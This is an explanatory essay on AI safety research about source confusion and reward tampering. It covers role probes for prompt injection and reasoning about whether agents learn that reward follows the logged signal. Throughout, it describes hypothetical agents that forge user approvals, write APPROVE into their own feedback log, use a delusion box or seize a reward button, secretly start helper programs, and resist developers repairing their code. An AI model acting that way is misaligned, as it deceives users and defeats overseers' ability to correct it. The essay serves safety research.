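Logs can show which label a sentence had, but they can't show how the model interpreted it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, developed role probes to measure this. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers with which the model represents each token as it processes the text. For a token with hidden state h, the probe calculates the probability of each role r as

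P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ exp(w_s · h + b_s),

where the sum runs over all the roles s, and training sets the weights w and the constants b. The researchers call the probability of the user role "Userness", and they define similar scores for the model's reasoning, its replies to the user, tool output and the system prompt.

To train the probe, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and made five copies of each passage, one under each role label. The copies had identical words, so the probe could tell them apart only by the label's effect on the hidden states. This choice of text is important because in real chats, text under the user label also sounds like a user, and a probe trained on it might just learn to recognise questions.

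They then applied the probe to a short conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct labels, the average reasoning score was 85% for the model's reasoning, 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the replies. The probe could identify the parts of a conversation even though it had never been trained on one. When the researchers deleted all the labels, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation under the user label, the reasoning scored 85% again, and its Userness was 2%.

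The probe had learned only the effect of labels, so something else in the text, probably its style, must have been producing the same effect. Phrases such as "The user wants" seem to put the model in much the same internal state as the label for reasoning does. When style and label conflicted, style had the greater effect.

The result held in 200 conversations with each of four models, this time with everything under the tool label. Each model wrote its own side of the conversations, so the last two columns show how it represented its own replies.

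| Model | Userness of user's text, user label | Userness of user's text, tool label | Reply score of own replies, assistant label | Reply score of own replies, tool label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

If the label decided the matter, every score under the tool label would be close to zero.

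These results make it less likely that Dwyer's first explanation is complete. When the researchers put gpt-oss-20b's ordinary replies under the user label, they still had a reply score of 92% and a Userness of 1%. So a harness that mislabelled ordinary assistant text might not by itself make a model like this one take the text for the user's. A sentence such as "yes, please commit" is more dangerous because it sounds like a user whatever its label.

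A plain statement that some text comes from the user also raises its Userness, which may be why the human prefix in Young's examples was so effective. For the system prompt, position matters more than the label. The researchers removed the labels from conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly labelled system prompt 100 tokens in. That prompt had a system score of about 5%, while unlabelled text at the beginning scored nearly 100%. This may be related to the reports of trouble in long conversations, but they did not test whether the user label also loses its effect with distance.

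The probes provide only limited evidence. The four models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the researchers did not test Claude, although they cite reports about it as examples of the same confusion. The probes also measured user-like text under the tool label, while an invented approval is user-like text that the model wrote in its own turn. Anyone with an open model could measure the second kind directly by having the model write "yes, please commit" and comparing the Userness of those words with that of the same words from a real user.

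A linear probe also detects only part of what a model represents. The labels had some effect in every row of the table, and the model may keep more information about them in a form the probe misses. The earlier finding that models could identify their own words almost perfectly over short distances suggests that at least some models keep such information. The problem may be that a model with this information doesn't always use it when deciding whether it has permission.

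Some evidence links the scores to models' behavior. Ye and colleagues found that the more strongly a model represented text from an untrusted source as coming from a trusted one, the more likely it was to follow instructions in that text.

### Do models notice words that are not theirs?

The same experiments tested the opposite mistake, in which a model takes someone else's words for its own. The researchers had another model write several hundred passages in the style of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning and put them under the user label. The imitations had an average reasoning score of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning. Rewording the imitations in plainer language, with the same content, lowered their score to 29%. They probably scored higher than the real reasoning because they contained more of the model's characteristic phrases.

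In their later write-up, Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models now mostly detect such imitations. The models seem to do this by distrusting reasoning that doesn't sound like their own, so they may still be judging by style. Such a model could wrongly reject its own writing when the style is unusual, and could accept a better imitation. The researchers consider this distrust a safety problem in itself.

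Asking a model what it remembers writing is an unreliable alternative. Ye and colleagues note that many models tell the user they did no reasoning before answering, even though the reasoning is in their input and affects the answer. They suggest this happens because training never rewards a model for mentioning its reasoning in a reply. Some models, including DeepSeek v4 and some versions of Claude, can quote their reasoning.

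Young points out that many chat systems really do delete a model's earlier reasoning when the user sends a new message. According to Anthropic's documentation, newer Claude models keep it by default, but his quick tests suggested that Claude Code deletes it anyway. He didn't consider the tests rigorous, partly because they relied on the model's account of what it could see.

A commenter described a cleverer check that doesn't depend on the model's claims about itself. They asked a Claude Opus model to make up a story in its reasoning and describe it in the next turn, then regenerated the description to get a second one of the same story. They then regenerated both turns and repeated the process with the new story. The two descriptions of the first story resembled each other, and so did the two of the second. One would expect this if the model could still use the hidden story, because a model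 that was guessing would have no reason to change its guess when the story changed. However, the commenter was recalling a single informal trial with only four descriptions.

Deleting a model's reasoning could make it more likely to mistake its own words for the user's. Suppose the keypad assistant reasons that its user would surely approve the email, then writes "yes, send it" in its reply. If the software deletes the reasoning, on the next turn the assistant sees a sentence that sounds like her but not the reasoning behind it. The label is then the main evidence that the assistant wrote the words, and the probes suggest that style can outweigh a label.

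### Marking the source inside the model

A role label appears only at the start of a message, so the model has to keep track of it through everything that follows. Ye and colleagues describe two kinds of proposals for making the source of the text easier to track, one that repeats the role signal throughout the text and one that builds it into the model's representation of every token.

To see how the second kind can work, recall that a language model begins by turning each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A simple way to mark the source is to add a second list that depends only on where the token came from:

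x = e(token) + s(source).

The word "yes" then has one representation if it came from the keyboard and another if the model sampled it. The software adds s when it builds the input, and the wording of the text can't change it. Text from a web page or a model may include a claim that the user wrote it, but the software will still mark that claim as coming from the web page or the model.

Marking each word with its source is a version of Ortega and colleagues' idea of treating a word from outside and the same word from the system as different symbols, but it needs fewer embeddings. With 100,000 tokens and five sources, separate symbols would need 500,000 embeddings, while one shared mark per source would bring the total to only 100,005. Because words from the same source share a mark, what the model learns about the source of one word can also carry over to words it has rarely seen from that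 source.

The model still has to learn to use the mark. If "yes, send it" always comes from the user in the training data, the model can identify the speaker by style and ignore the mark without doing worse in training. The developers would need examples in which the same words appear with different marks and call for different actions. For instance, the model should send the email if "yes, send it" has the user's mark, but wait if it has the assistant's own.

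Ye and colleagues followed the role scores through the layers of all four models, and text under the tool label stayed close in score to the same text under its correct label. A mark added only at the input could also lose its influence in this way. Some of the designs they cite alter the model's intermediate layers as well as the input.

The researchers suggest using role probes to test whether a defence changes how a model represents roles or merely teaches it to recognise more patterns. They leave that comparison to future work, but their table gives a baseline. A successful defence would lower the Userness of user-like text under the tool label from between 76% and 88% to near zero. For the keypad assistant, it would have to do the same for user-like sentences in the assistant's own turn.

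Anthropic's change to its background notices is much easier to make, because it only adds a sentence to the input. The change relies on the model's sensitivity to plain statements, which can mislead the model in other cases. The added sentence may well prevent many mistakes, but the model could still give it too little weight.

Source marks are correct only if the software identifies the source correctly. When Claude Code treated a scheduled task as keyboard input, a source mark would have mislabeled every token of that task. Even a correct mark shows only that "yes, send it" came through the keyboard. Showing that a person typed it would require something like a signed approval from separate hardware.

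## Can feedback data show an agent that a person is the source?

Even if every label in the keypad assistant's input is correct and the log records every press accurately, the assistant still has to learn what its rewards depend on. It would expect a thousand approvals that match the user's opinion whether reward follows her opinion or whatever the log contains. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that observation can never establish that reward follows the person's opinion. If a capable agent investigates, it will probably conclude that reward follows the signal rather than the person's opinion.

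### A magic box and a camera

The argument starts with a thought experiment that removes the difficulty of judging how good the world is. A magic box always displays the correct answer as a number between 0 and 1, a fraction of how good the world could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits from the picture, and the agent receives the number as its reward. The agent starts without a model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions affect the number.

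Two world models fit everything the agent has seen. In the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box. In the proximal model, it equals the number the camera records. (Distal means far from the agent, and proximal means near it.) In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen adds another model, in which the reward equals the number sent down a wire after the program has read the digits. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, all these models predict the same rewards, and Cohen considers the distal and proximal models equally correct.

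The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* describes an experiment the agent can use to tell the two models apart. The agent puts a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, so the agent rejects the distal model, in which the reward is the number on the box. This result was predictable because the learning algorithm uses whatever number reaches it. The reward could match the box's number only if that number reached the algorithm despite the paper.

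More generally, the agent can't separate a message from what the message is about. A large reward may mean that the world is satisfactory, or that the act of sending the reward satisfied the designers, and Cohen and colleagues write that "no observation can refute that". Punishment is also ambiguous. *Reward Function Design* points out that a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught lying.

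### One disagreement outweighs a thousand agreements

Let J be the hypothesis that the assistant's reward follows the user's judgement, and B the hypothesis that it follows the byte in the log, the small piece of data that stands for APPROVE or REJECT. Suppose the assistant starts with odds of 10 to 1 in favour of J. Each reward multiplies the odds by how probable it was under J compared with B:

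new odds = old odds × P(reward | J) / P(reward | B)

Her judgement and the byte agree in each of 1,000 trials. J and B give each reward the same probability, so each trial multiplies the odds by 1, and they stay at 10 to 1. The assistant has learned a lot about her taste in emails, but nothing about whether its reward depends on her or on the log.

Then a software fault turns a REJECT into an APPROVE. The user has told the assistant in the chat that the draft was dreadful, but the training program uses the byte and gives a reward of 1. That reward had a probability of 1 under B and 0.01 under J. The 0.01 allows for other explanations, such as that she was joking. The odds become 10 × 0.01 / 1 = 0.1, or 1 to 10. A second fault of the same kind would make them 1 to 1,000.

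The chat message is essential here, because without it the assistant could reconcile the reward with J by supposing that she liked the draft. A higher starting confidence in J would only delay the change. Starting odds of a million to 1 in favor of J would become even after three such faults.

Finding the false entry and deleting it before training doesn't produce data that can separate B from J. The draft then earns no reward, which refutes B as it stands, but B needs only a small change, to "reward follows the byte that is still in the log when training begins". This version correctly predicts the 1,000 earlier rewards and the lack of one for this draft. J, with the proviso that deleted entries earn nothing, predicts the same. Correcting the entry to REJECT doesn't help either, because both hypotheses then predict a reward of 0.

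In the interview, Cohen discusses a similar repair, in which trainers could show the agent some false numbers and press a button to mark those rewards as wrong. The proximal model then becomes "reward is the number the camera sees, as long as nobody presses the button". Cohen thinks that enough repairs like this might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent never considers it, and he wants researchers to find out whether that is reasonable.

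Deleting and correcting feedback in the log may not show the assistant that a person is the source. Developers have to make these repairs before the update, and the update always uses some final value. However many repairs they make, the data will still fit the hypothesis that reward is that final value. If the log were inside a sealed keypad, the assistant could still conclude that reward depends on the key.

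Richer feedback has the same weakness. Cohen defends the paper's assumptions in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, which discusses asking people to rate sequences of actions an agent might take. In one sequence, the agent secretly starts helper programs and keeps its own observations looking normal. A person who sees only those actions and observations may notice nothing wrong and rate the sequence highly, so the agent learns from such ratings what looks good to the rater.

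### What the argument assumes

Cohen and colleagues' conclusion depends on a few assumptions. The essay lists six and gives Cohen's estimates of how often they might fail. The estimates are deliberately optimistic about human survival and apply to a future in which at least ten groups run very advanced agents without trying to avoid the assumptions.

| Assumption | Cohen's estimate |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a person | 10% chance that this fails for at least 5% of agents |
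| The agent understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them | 40% chance that this fails for at least 40% |
| The agent has no large initial bias against the proximal model | 25% chance that this fails for at least 35% |
| The agent can separate the two models by experiment at little cost | 30% chance that this fails for at least 30% |
| If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | 15% chance that this fails for at least 10% |
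| A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any game it is possible to win | 5% chance that this fails for at least 1% |

These figures are one researcher's judgements, from an essay arguing that the risk of catastrophe exceeds 35%. The researcher's reasons are more useful than the figures.

An agent that has to learn new tasks quickly seems to need to form hypotheses about where its reward comes from. Cohen imagines one that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use its early attempts to learn what earns points. A system with one fixed task may not need such hypotheses, as the thermostat shows.

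The keypad assistant is somewhere in between. It has probably read about how developers train assistants, so it could form hypothesis B. But in ordinary training it never sees its rewards, so it can't check its hypotheses against them. The argument applies most directly to the paper's idealised agent, which observes information about its goal and plans accordingly.

An agent might also form both hypotheses but have no reason to test them, for example if it considers one a billion times more likely than the other and is trying to maximise only its next five rewards. Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent that violates the assumption about rational learning. He thinks a penalty for departing from human behaviour, similar to the one language-model developers use, could also make an agent violate it by accident. He expects such penalties to become much less useful once agents surpass people.

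Whether the assumption about initial bias holds depends heavily on the task. For a program that has only encountered chessboards, "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than the proximal model, which includes the Earth, a computer and a memory cell recording who won. Cohen accepts that such a program could dismiss the proximal model. One standard way to favour simplicity is to halve a hypothesis's prior probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. On that rule, 20 extra bits give odds of about a million to 1, while the keypad's odds of 10 to 1 correspond to only 3.3 bits.

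The difference between B and J is plausibly small for an assistant that tidies files and repairs software, because it already has to represent keyboards, logs and programs. To predict the byte, it also has to predict the user's judgement, which normally determines the byte. So B is roughly the same model of the user as J, plus a short description of the channel.

An assistant with write access to the log could experiment by changing one entry among thousands, which would risk very little reward. A chess program can hardly run a comparable experiment, because it can only make chess moves. Developers can make experiments less worthwhile by building an agent that optimizes only for near-term reward, since a test would then take up a larger share of the time that counts. An agent that has stopped learning can't benefit from an experiment.

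These defences are weaker than they look, because the agent may not need to run an experiment. The assistant did not cause the software fault that reversed its odds, and only had to notice the fault and see the reward that followed.

The remaining two assumptions concern what the agent can achieve and whether people could stop it. Cohen suggests that the first might not hold if an agent and its operator were confined together, and he doesn't apply the second to agents with only human-level ability. Neither assumption affects the ambiguity in the data, but both matter for the paper's further conclusion that the agent would seize control of its reward. That conclusion also depends on whether an agent that accepted B would act on it.

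### The unwanted model may be the accurate one

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of learning agents, has pointed out that the model that best fits the data may be one in which reward comes from a physical source, such as a button. The model the designers want, in which reward reflects someone's values, may predict less accurately. In the keypad example, B gained its lead by correctly predicting the reward after the fault. Training the assistant to predict rewards more accurately would therefore strengthen the belief its designers don't want.

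Accepting B is also not source misattribution. On the test evening when the user is at home and the self-check routine writes the approvals, an assistant that accepts B can correctly predict both that it will get a reward and that she won't remember approving anything.

An assistant that attributes the routine's approvals to her is wrong about who acted, and evidence from outside the feedback can correct it. She can say that she was at home, or a camera can show that her chair was empty. But evidence that a person pressed the key doesn't settle the choice between J and B, because under B she is only the usual cause of the byte.

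### Recovering a reward the learner never sees

Feedback can reveal a person's hidden satisfaction if the designers supply enough assumptions. In interaction-grounded learning, a machine observes a situation x, takes an action a and receives feedback y, but never observes the reward r, which is 1 if the person is satisfied and 0 otherwise. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person who imagines a number while a scanner records brain activity. The machine displays a guess and has to work out from the recording whether the guess was right, without being told which signals mean "right".

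The task is impossible without further assumptions. If the feedback merely repeats the situation and the action, it gives the machine no new information, so the machine cannot distinguish between worlds with different rewards.

An earlier method assumes that the feedback depends only on whether the person is satisfied. For this to hold, the keypad user must react the same way to every good draft, whatever its topic. The method searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a decoder (a function that turns feedback into an estimated reward). It picks the pair in which the decoder's estimate for the policy most exceeds its estimate for a policy the designers know to be poor.

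This fails when the feedback contains the machine's own action. For instance, the scanner records the person seeing the displayed number as well as reacting to it. Xie and colleagues illustrate the failure with ten numbered situations and ten numbered actions. The right action has the same number as the situation. The feedback is the last digit of a sum: the action's number, plus 1 if the action was right. The poor policy chooses at random.

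The best policy scores 0 with every decoder, because it produces each feedback value exactly as often as random choice does. A policy that always takes action 1 is nearly useless, but it produces the feedback value 1 nine times in ten, compared with one time in ten for random choice. With a decoder that treats 1 as satisfaction, it scores 0.8. The method therefore ranks this policy above the best one, because the decoder treats a trace of the machine's own action as approval. Xie and colleagues give a score of 0.9 with a different decoder, but their calculation treats action 1 as right in every situation.

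Their new method avoids this by examining each action separately. It assumes that once the action and the person's satisfaction are fixed, the feedback doesn't depend on the situation. For each action it trains a predictor f, which estimates satisfaction from the situation, and a decoder ψ, which estimates it from the feedback. Training makes the two agree on real pairs of situation and feedback and disagree on shuffled pairs, by minimising

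L = E_real[(f − ψ)²] − E_shuffled[(f − ψ)²],

where E stands for an average. Without the second term, f and ψ could agree perfectly by always predicting 0. Under the assumption, the expression simplifies to

L = −2ρ(1 − ρ)(f₁ − f₀)(ψ₁ − ψ₀),

where ρ is the share of cases in which that action satisfies the person. The subscripts 1 and 0 mark the average estimates for satisfied and dissatisfied cases. The best f and ψ are therefore the ones that separate those cases most widely.

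Suppose the keypad user comments on every draft, and the method looks only at drafts that cancel a booking. The word "cancelled" may appear in all her comments and so can't distinguish one case from another, but her tone can, because it varies with whether she wanted to travel. The method assumes that only her satisfaction connects her tone to whether she wanted to travel.

The method still can't distinguish satisfaction from dissatisfaction, because swapping 0 and 1 throughout would produce the same data. To determine which is which, the designers need a policy that they know does badly, or well, for each action. For example, they may know that randomly chosen drafts please her less than half the time. They also assume that the feedback contains enough information to decode her satisfaction, and that the situation helps to predict it. Under these assumptions, Xie and colleagues prove that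 the method learns a nearly optimal policy. They also tested it on standard classification datasets and on a simulated brain–computer interface that used real scans.

Suppose the assistant's self-check routine adds a verdict to the user's comments. If the routine approves every cancellation, its verdict is constant for that action and the method ignores it, which is an advantage over the earlier method. But if the routine approves cancellations only when the request sounds urgent, the feedback varies with the situation even when the user's satisfaction stays the same. That breaks the method's central assumption, and the method may learn the routine's standard instead of the user's.

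Interaction-grounded learning therefore doesn't refute Cohen's argument. It finds a hidden variable behind the feedback because its designers assumed that one existed and belonged to the person. It also treats each situation as independent of earlier actions, so it doesn't cover an assistant that can change the log and affect its later feedback.

### Letting people reject a hypothesis

Demski has proposed "complete" feedback, which lets people correct the hypotheses behind a system's predictions as well as judge its results. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a user can penalize a draft, but she can't use rewards to reject the hypothesis that whatever she rewards is good, because that hypothesis fits any reward she gives.

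He describes the idea using a logical inductor, a theoretical learner that sets its probabilities by running a market. Each claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true, and the share's price is the claim's probability. Simple programs trade these shares, and the ones that bet well gain money and influence. With complete feedback, a trainer can add any trader she likes. Suppose one trader buys 20 shares in "this draft is good" whenever the log contains APPROVE. The trainer can add another that predicts this purchase and sells 20 shares, which cancels the purchase's effect on the price.

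Trainers would also teach the system which feedback is legitimate. The system would accept the feedback it had already received, but it wouldn't have to trust feedback it expected in the future. Trainers would teach it to distrust any approval it could get by manipulating a person, so that manipulation would gain it nothing. The keypad assistant's trainers could mark two approvals as illegitimate, one that the self-check routine wrote and one that the user gave after reading a misleading summary. They would have to hope that the assistant applied the lesson to cases they hadn't thought of.

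Demski considers complete feedback necessary for safety but far from sufficient. He thinks a modified logical inductor could provide guarantees about what such a system learns, but he leaves the question open. A hypothesis with enough initial influence might manipulate the trainers into reinforcing it before they recognised the danger. A system that wrongly judged a correction to be corrupt might modify itself to ignore similar corrections. Demski asks whether one design could prevent this and also remove the incentive to manipulate people.

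A trainer also needs a channel to teach the system which feedback is legitimate. When she marks the routine's approvals as illegitimate, her decision reaches the system as data, and the system could conclude that any feedback without that mark is legitimate. She can reject this hypothesis too, but only by sending another message.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, objects that logical inductors are about beliefs, whereas correcting an AI mainly means changing what it wants. He says being able to make an AI believe that the sky is green might be useful, but he finds it a strange example of correction. He also thinks it is risky to edit a system's beliefs while its training keeps pushing them towards accuracy, because the system may learn a way around the edit.

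The keypad odds illustrate the risk. After the first fault, they were 10 to 1 against J. If a trainer then rejects B and the system multiplies the odds by 1,000, they become 100 to 1 in favour of J. If rewards continue to update the odds, the next fault makes them even, and another makes them 100 to 1 against J.

Byrnes does not object to feedback that chooses between equally accurate predictions. For example, a system that acts on its predictions about itself will be right whether it predicts that it will stand up or stay seated. A trainer can choose between these predictions without making the system less accurate, and Byrnes would describe this as choosing the system's preferences.

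Demski replies that a logical inductor can represent desires as well as facts. An ordinary reinforcement learning program similarly uses its prediction of future reward to decide what to do. He adds that beliefs are partly decisions, because they can affect the world when people see them.

If the assistant estimated separately which reward will arrive and whether the draft is good, that would address much of Byrnes's objection. It would base the first estimate on the reward data, which B predicts accurately. Trainers could reject B as an account of whether the draft is good without making any reward prediction worse. But the assistant could not check the second estimate against rewards, so that estimate would depend heavily on which messages it accepted as legitimate. A forged correction could then do more damage than a forged approval, because it could change how the assistant judges every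 later draft.

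## Would an agent choose self-generated reward while knowing its source?

An assistant that believes its reward depends on the byte in the log may also realise that it could write the byte itself. If it did, it would know that the approval was its own. Whether it would write the byte depends on what it is trying to achieve, and researchers disagree about whether training makes an agent pursue reward at all. Some have proposed objectives and training methods under which the agent would gain nothing by writing the byte.

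### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a hypothetical agent that can rewrite whatever it observes. Everything the world sends to the agent first passes through a delusion box, which runs a program. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box. The first program leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that turns any observation into any other.

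Ring and Orseau compared four variants of AIXI that get utility from different things. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable world consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected utility. No computer could run it, but it shows what an agent would do if it pursued its objective as well as possible.

The reinforcement learning agent gets utility from a reward between 0 and 1, which arrives as part of each observation. It can program the box to replace that number with 1. Let P be the agent's probability that it has a working box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that a world without a box would pay the full reward. So the agent will start using the box, at the latest, when

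P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

If the keypad assistant were such an agent and expected an average reward of 0.7, it would use the box once it was 77% sure it had one. With an average of 0.2, it would need to be only 56% sure.

This calculation doesn't involve a false belief. The agent expects a reward of 1 because it knows its own program will write a 1. If someone asked it whether the user had approved anything, it could correctly answer no. The agent changes only the reward, so it still receives accurate information about everything else.

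The goal-seeking agent and the prediction-seeking agent also use the box, but to do so they must give up accurate observations of the world. The goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. If it needed five steps to book a trip and two to show itself a fake confirmation, it would choose the fake when it was more than 12.5% sure that the box worked. The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for predicting its next observation, so it makes the box produce observations that are easy to predict.

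Only the knowledge-seeking agent mostly leaves the box alone. It gets utility from ruling out possible worlds, and it learns little about the outside world from a message it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that already knows the true environment, and they expect a learning version to behave similarly. This agent would be an odd assistant, though, because it would seek information whether doing so pleased or annoyed its user.

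Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's code. Under simplified conditions, the best reinforcement learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. The box already provides the maximum reward at every step, so the agent can lose reward only if something alters the code that operates the box. An assistant that had taken control of its own reward might therefore try to stop its developers from repairing the log.

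### Does training make an agent want reward?

Ring and Orseau's agent pursues reward because it is defined to do so. Developers don't define a neural network's goal this way, and a network trained with reward may end up pursuing something other than reward.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that reward shapes an agent's behaviour without necessarily becoming its goal. Suppose a person trains an AI to put trash in a bin by pressing a button each time it succeeds. The AI is attending to the trash at the time, so each press strengthens its trash-related thinking. Later it learns that the button causes these changes. It could press the button itself, but that would train it to press buttons, and it would then put away less trash. That would be bad by its current standards, so it leaves the button alone.

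The argument depends on when the AI first presses the button. If it does so early in training, while it is trying things at random, the reward will reinforce pressing the button. Turner's solution is to keep the button out of reach until the AI can foresee the effects of pressing it. Under the keypad's update rule, an assistant that happened to write APPROVE into the log instead of doing a task would become more likely to write it again, even if it had not wanted reward beforehand.

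Byrnes expects a different result if the agent can see the button. He is considering agents that keep learning while they work, and that plan using a world model and a learned sense of which outcomes are good, as he thinks human brains do. If developers wire the reward to a button on a wall, each press is a conspicuous event just before the reward. He expects that after only a few presses, the agent would want the button pressed. Similarly, people need only one delicious meal at a restaurant to start planning how to get back there. The developers could then promise the agent a press in return for, say, writing an app, but Byrnes calls this a terrible plan because a sufficiently capable agent would try to seize the button.

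Wanting the button press is different from wanting the reward, just as a hungry person wants food rather than the signal that eating produces in the brain. A video of a press wouldn't satisfy the agent for long, since no reward would follow it. Byrnes also thinks the agent could know about the wire behind the button and not want to short it, because by its present values it would object to a plan that destroys the button it cares about and teaches it to stop caring. Shorting the wire once could still change what the agent wants, much as taking an addictive drug might make a person addicted even though understanding how the drug works doesn't.

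One critic replied that this outcome is delicate. A simple agent might enjoy videos of the button, and a smarter one would care about the real button. An even smarter agent might notice that a wire connects the button to its reward circuit and begin to care about events closer to the reward signal. Byrnes answered that caring about the button is a preference rather than a mistaken belief, so learning more about the wire doesn't have to change it.

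The two positions are hard to tell apart while every press brings a reward and nothing else does, but an accident could distinguish them. If an agent learns as Byrnes describes, the software fault that turned the user's REJECT into an APPROVE would give it a reward without approval, which might change what it wanted as well as what it believed. So the critic's worry could come true even if intelligence alone never shifted the agent's attention to the wire.

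Byrnes thinks he and Turner disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. Turner was probably thinking mostly of training methods that adjust behaviour directly, as the keypad's update rule does, without a world model for planning. Byrnes also considers hiding the button. People would pause the agent after it sent an email, decide on a score and deliver the reward as they restarted it, so the agent never saw anyone react. It might then find sending a good email satisfying in itself. He still expects trouble, because the agent could learn to value seeming to do the task.

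Experimenters could distinguish some of these motives by extending the earlier choice between working on Tuesday and working on Wednesday. Suppose the assistant knows how its drafts will be approved each day. On Tuesday its self-check routine will approve every draft, on Wednesday a friend of the user will press APPROVE for nine in ten without reading them, and on Thursday the user will read them and approve seven in ten. An assistant that wants reward should choose Tuesday, one that wants a person to press the key should choose Wednesday, and one that wants the user's own judgement should choose Thursday. An assistant that cares only about writing good emails might choose any of the three.

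### Imagined approval

Self-generated approval can also discourage manipulation. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, starts from two problems that Demski distinguished. (Byrnes rejects IDA, a proposed way of training AI systems.) The first is that an agent trying to maximise a function's output has a reason to edit the function. Its designers can remove that reason by making the agent judge plans with its current function. The second is that an agent trying to maximise a person's evaluation has a reason to deceive her. The matching remedy is to judge each plan by what she thinks now, before the agent can influence her. A plan to brainwash her then gets a low score, because she currently dislikes the idea.

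No one could check every plan a machine considers, so the machine would need a learned stand-in for the person overseeing it. Byrnes thinks people already have such stand-ins for those they admire. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's praise and may be confident that he could trick Hugh into giving it. But when he thinks about the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled, and the plan immediately feels bad. Byrnes attributes this to a hypothesised innate drive he calls Approval Reward, which makes other people's approval pleasant and makes imagining it pleasant too, though less so. He suggests people may seek this fainter pleasure 10,000 times a day, often without noticing.

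Alex generates this approval himself, and he can know that Hugh isn't in the room. Imagined approval can still keep Alex honest because he imagines Hugh approving only of plans that he expects the real Hugh to like. The delusion box, by contrast, gives him whatever reward it has been set to give.

A machine's imagined supervisor could still be wrong. One commenter asked what would correct imagined approval if it diverged from what was good. Another asked what would happen if an AI sought approval from the collective it belonged to rather than from people, and the collective's values drifted. If that collective consists of copies of the AI, their approval is still self-generated. Byrnes points out that a stand-in for a person shares that person's limits, so it can't evaluate a plan based on concepts the person doesn't understand. He suggests studying human pride but says he has no plan for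 building it into an AI.

Imagining approval would help the keypad assistant choose among drafts, but it would be dangerous if the assistant lost track of what it had imagined. "She would approve this" is a prediction and doesn't give the assistant permission to send anything. If the assistant later remembers the prediction as "she approved this", it has made a source misattribution.

### Changing the objective

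To find objectives that give an agent no reason to tamper, Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what can affect what. However capable an agent is, it can have a reason to change something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to the reward it is trying to maximise. Such a path doesn't prove that the agent has a reason. For example, an agent that already gets the maximum reward in every situation has no reason to tamper, even if a path exists.

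They separate tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. If the keypad assistant alters the training program so that REJECT also gives a reward of 1, it has changed the function. If it leaves the program alone but writes a false APPROVE in the log the program reads, it has changed the input. But if developers train a reward model on the log, the false row changes the function, because it changes the scores the model will give.

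Their running example is a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward is

R = d × (number of diamonds in the area) + r × (number of rocks in the area).

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so d should be 1 and r should be −1. The program starts with the wrong values and rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the program gets the right values. The agent can also switch d or r between −1 and 1 by stepping on a tile. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both to 1 and deliver everything it can find.

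One remedy is to make the agent evaluate its whole future with the reward function it has now. If S_t is the state of the world at time t and Θ_t is the reward function installed at that time, the agent's objective at time k changes from the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) to the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k). The agent no longer gains anything extra by planning to change the function later, because the current function scores all future states.

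This remedy can have a side effect, depending on how the agent predicts its own future behaviour. If the agent expects its later self to follow whatever function is installed by then, it has a reason to protect the current one. In the grid, it stays off the tiles but also avoids the user so that it can keep collecting rocks. If it plans as though it will always follow its current function, it has no reason to avoid the user or step on the tiles. The user can then correct it, but it is less prepared for a new objective.

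A different approach treats the right reward function as an unknown fact about the user and her feedback as evidence about it. The agent has no reason to add a false row to the log, because the row wouldn't change what she wants. It may want more informative feedback, which is usually good but could lead it to interrogate her. Designers also have to specify how likely each piece of feedback is, given what she might want. If their rule assumes that every row came from a sensible user, the agent will misread rows it wrote itself and could suffer from an auto-suggestive delusion, even though it was built to avoid tampering.

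Designers can avoid writing that rule by asking what reward function the user would have provided if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as going to her and staying there. The agent's real actions can't change the answer, although the agent may have to predict what she would have done.

None of these changes protects the reward function's inputs. In a second version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to what it sees, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. The reward function counts them and rewards the agent for them, just as a program reading the magic box would accept a number written on a piece of paper. A function given the agent's entire history could reward only the right sequence of moves, but its designers would already have to know that sequence.

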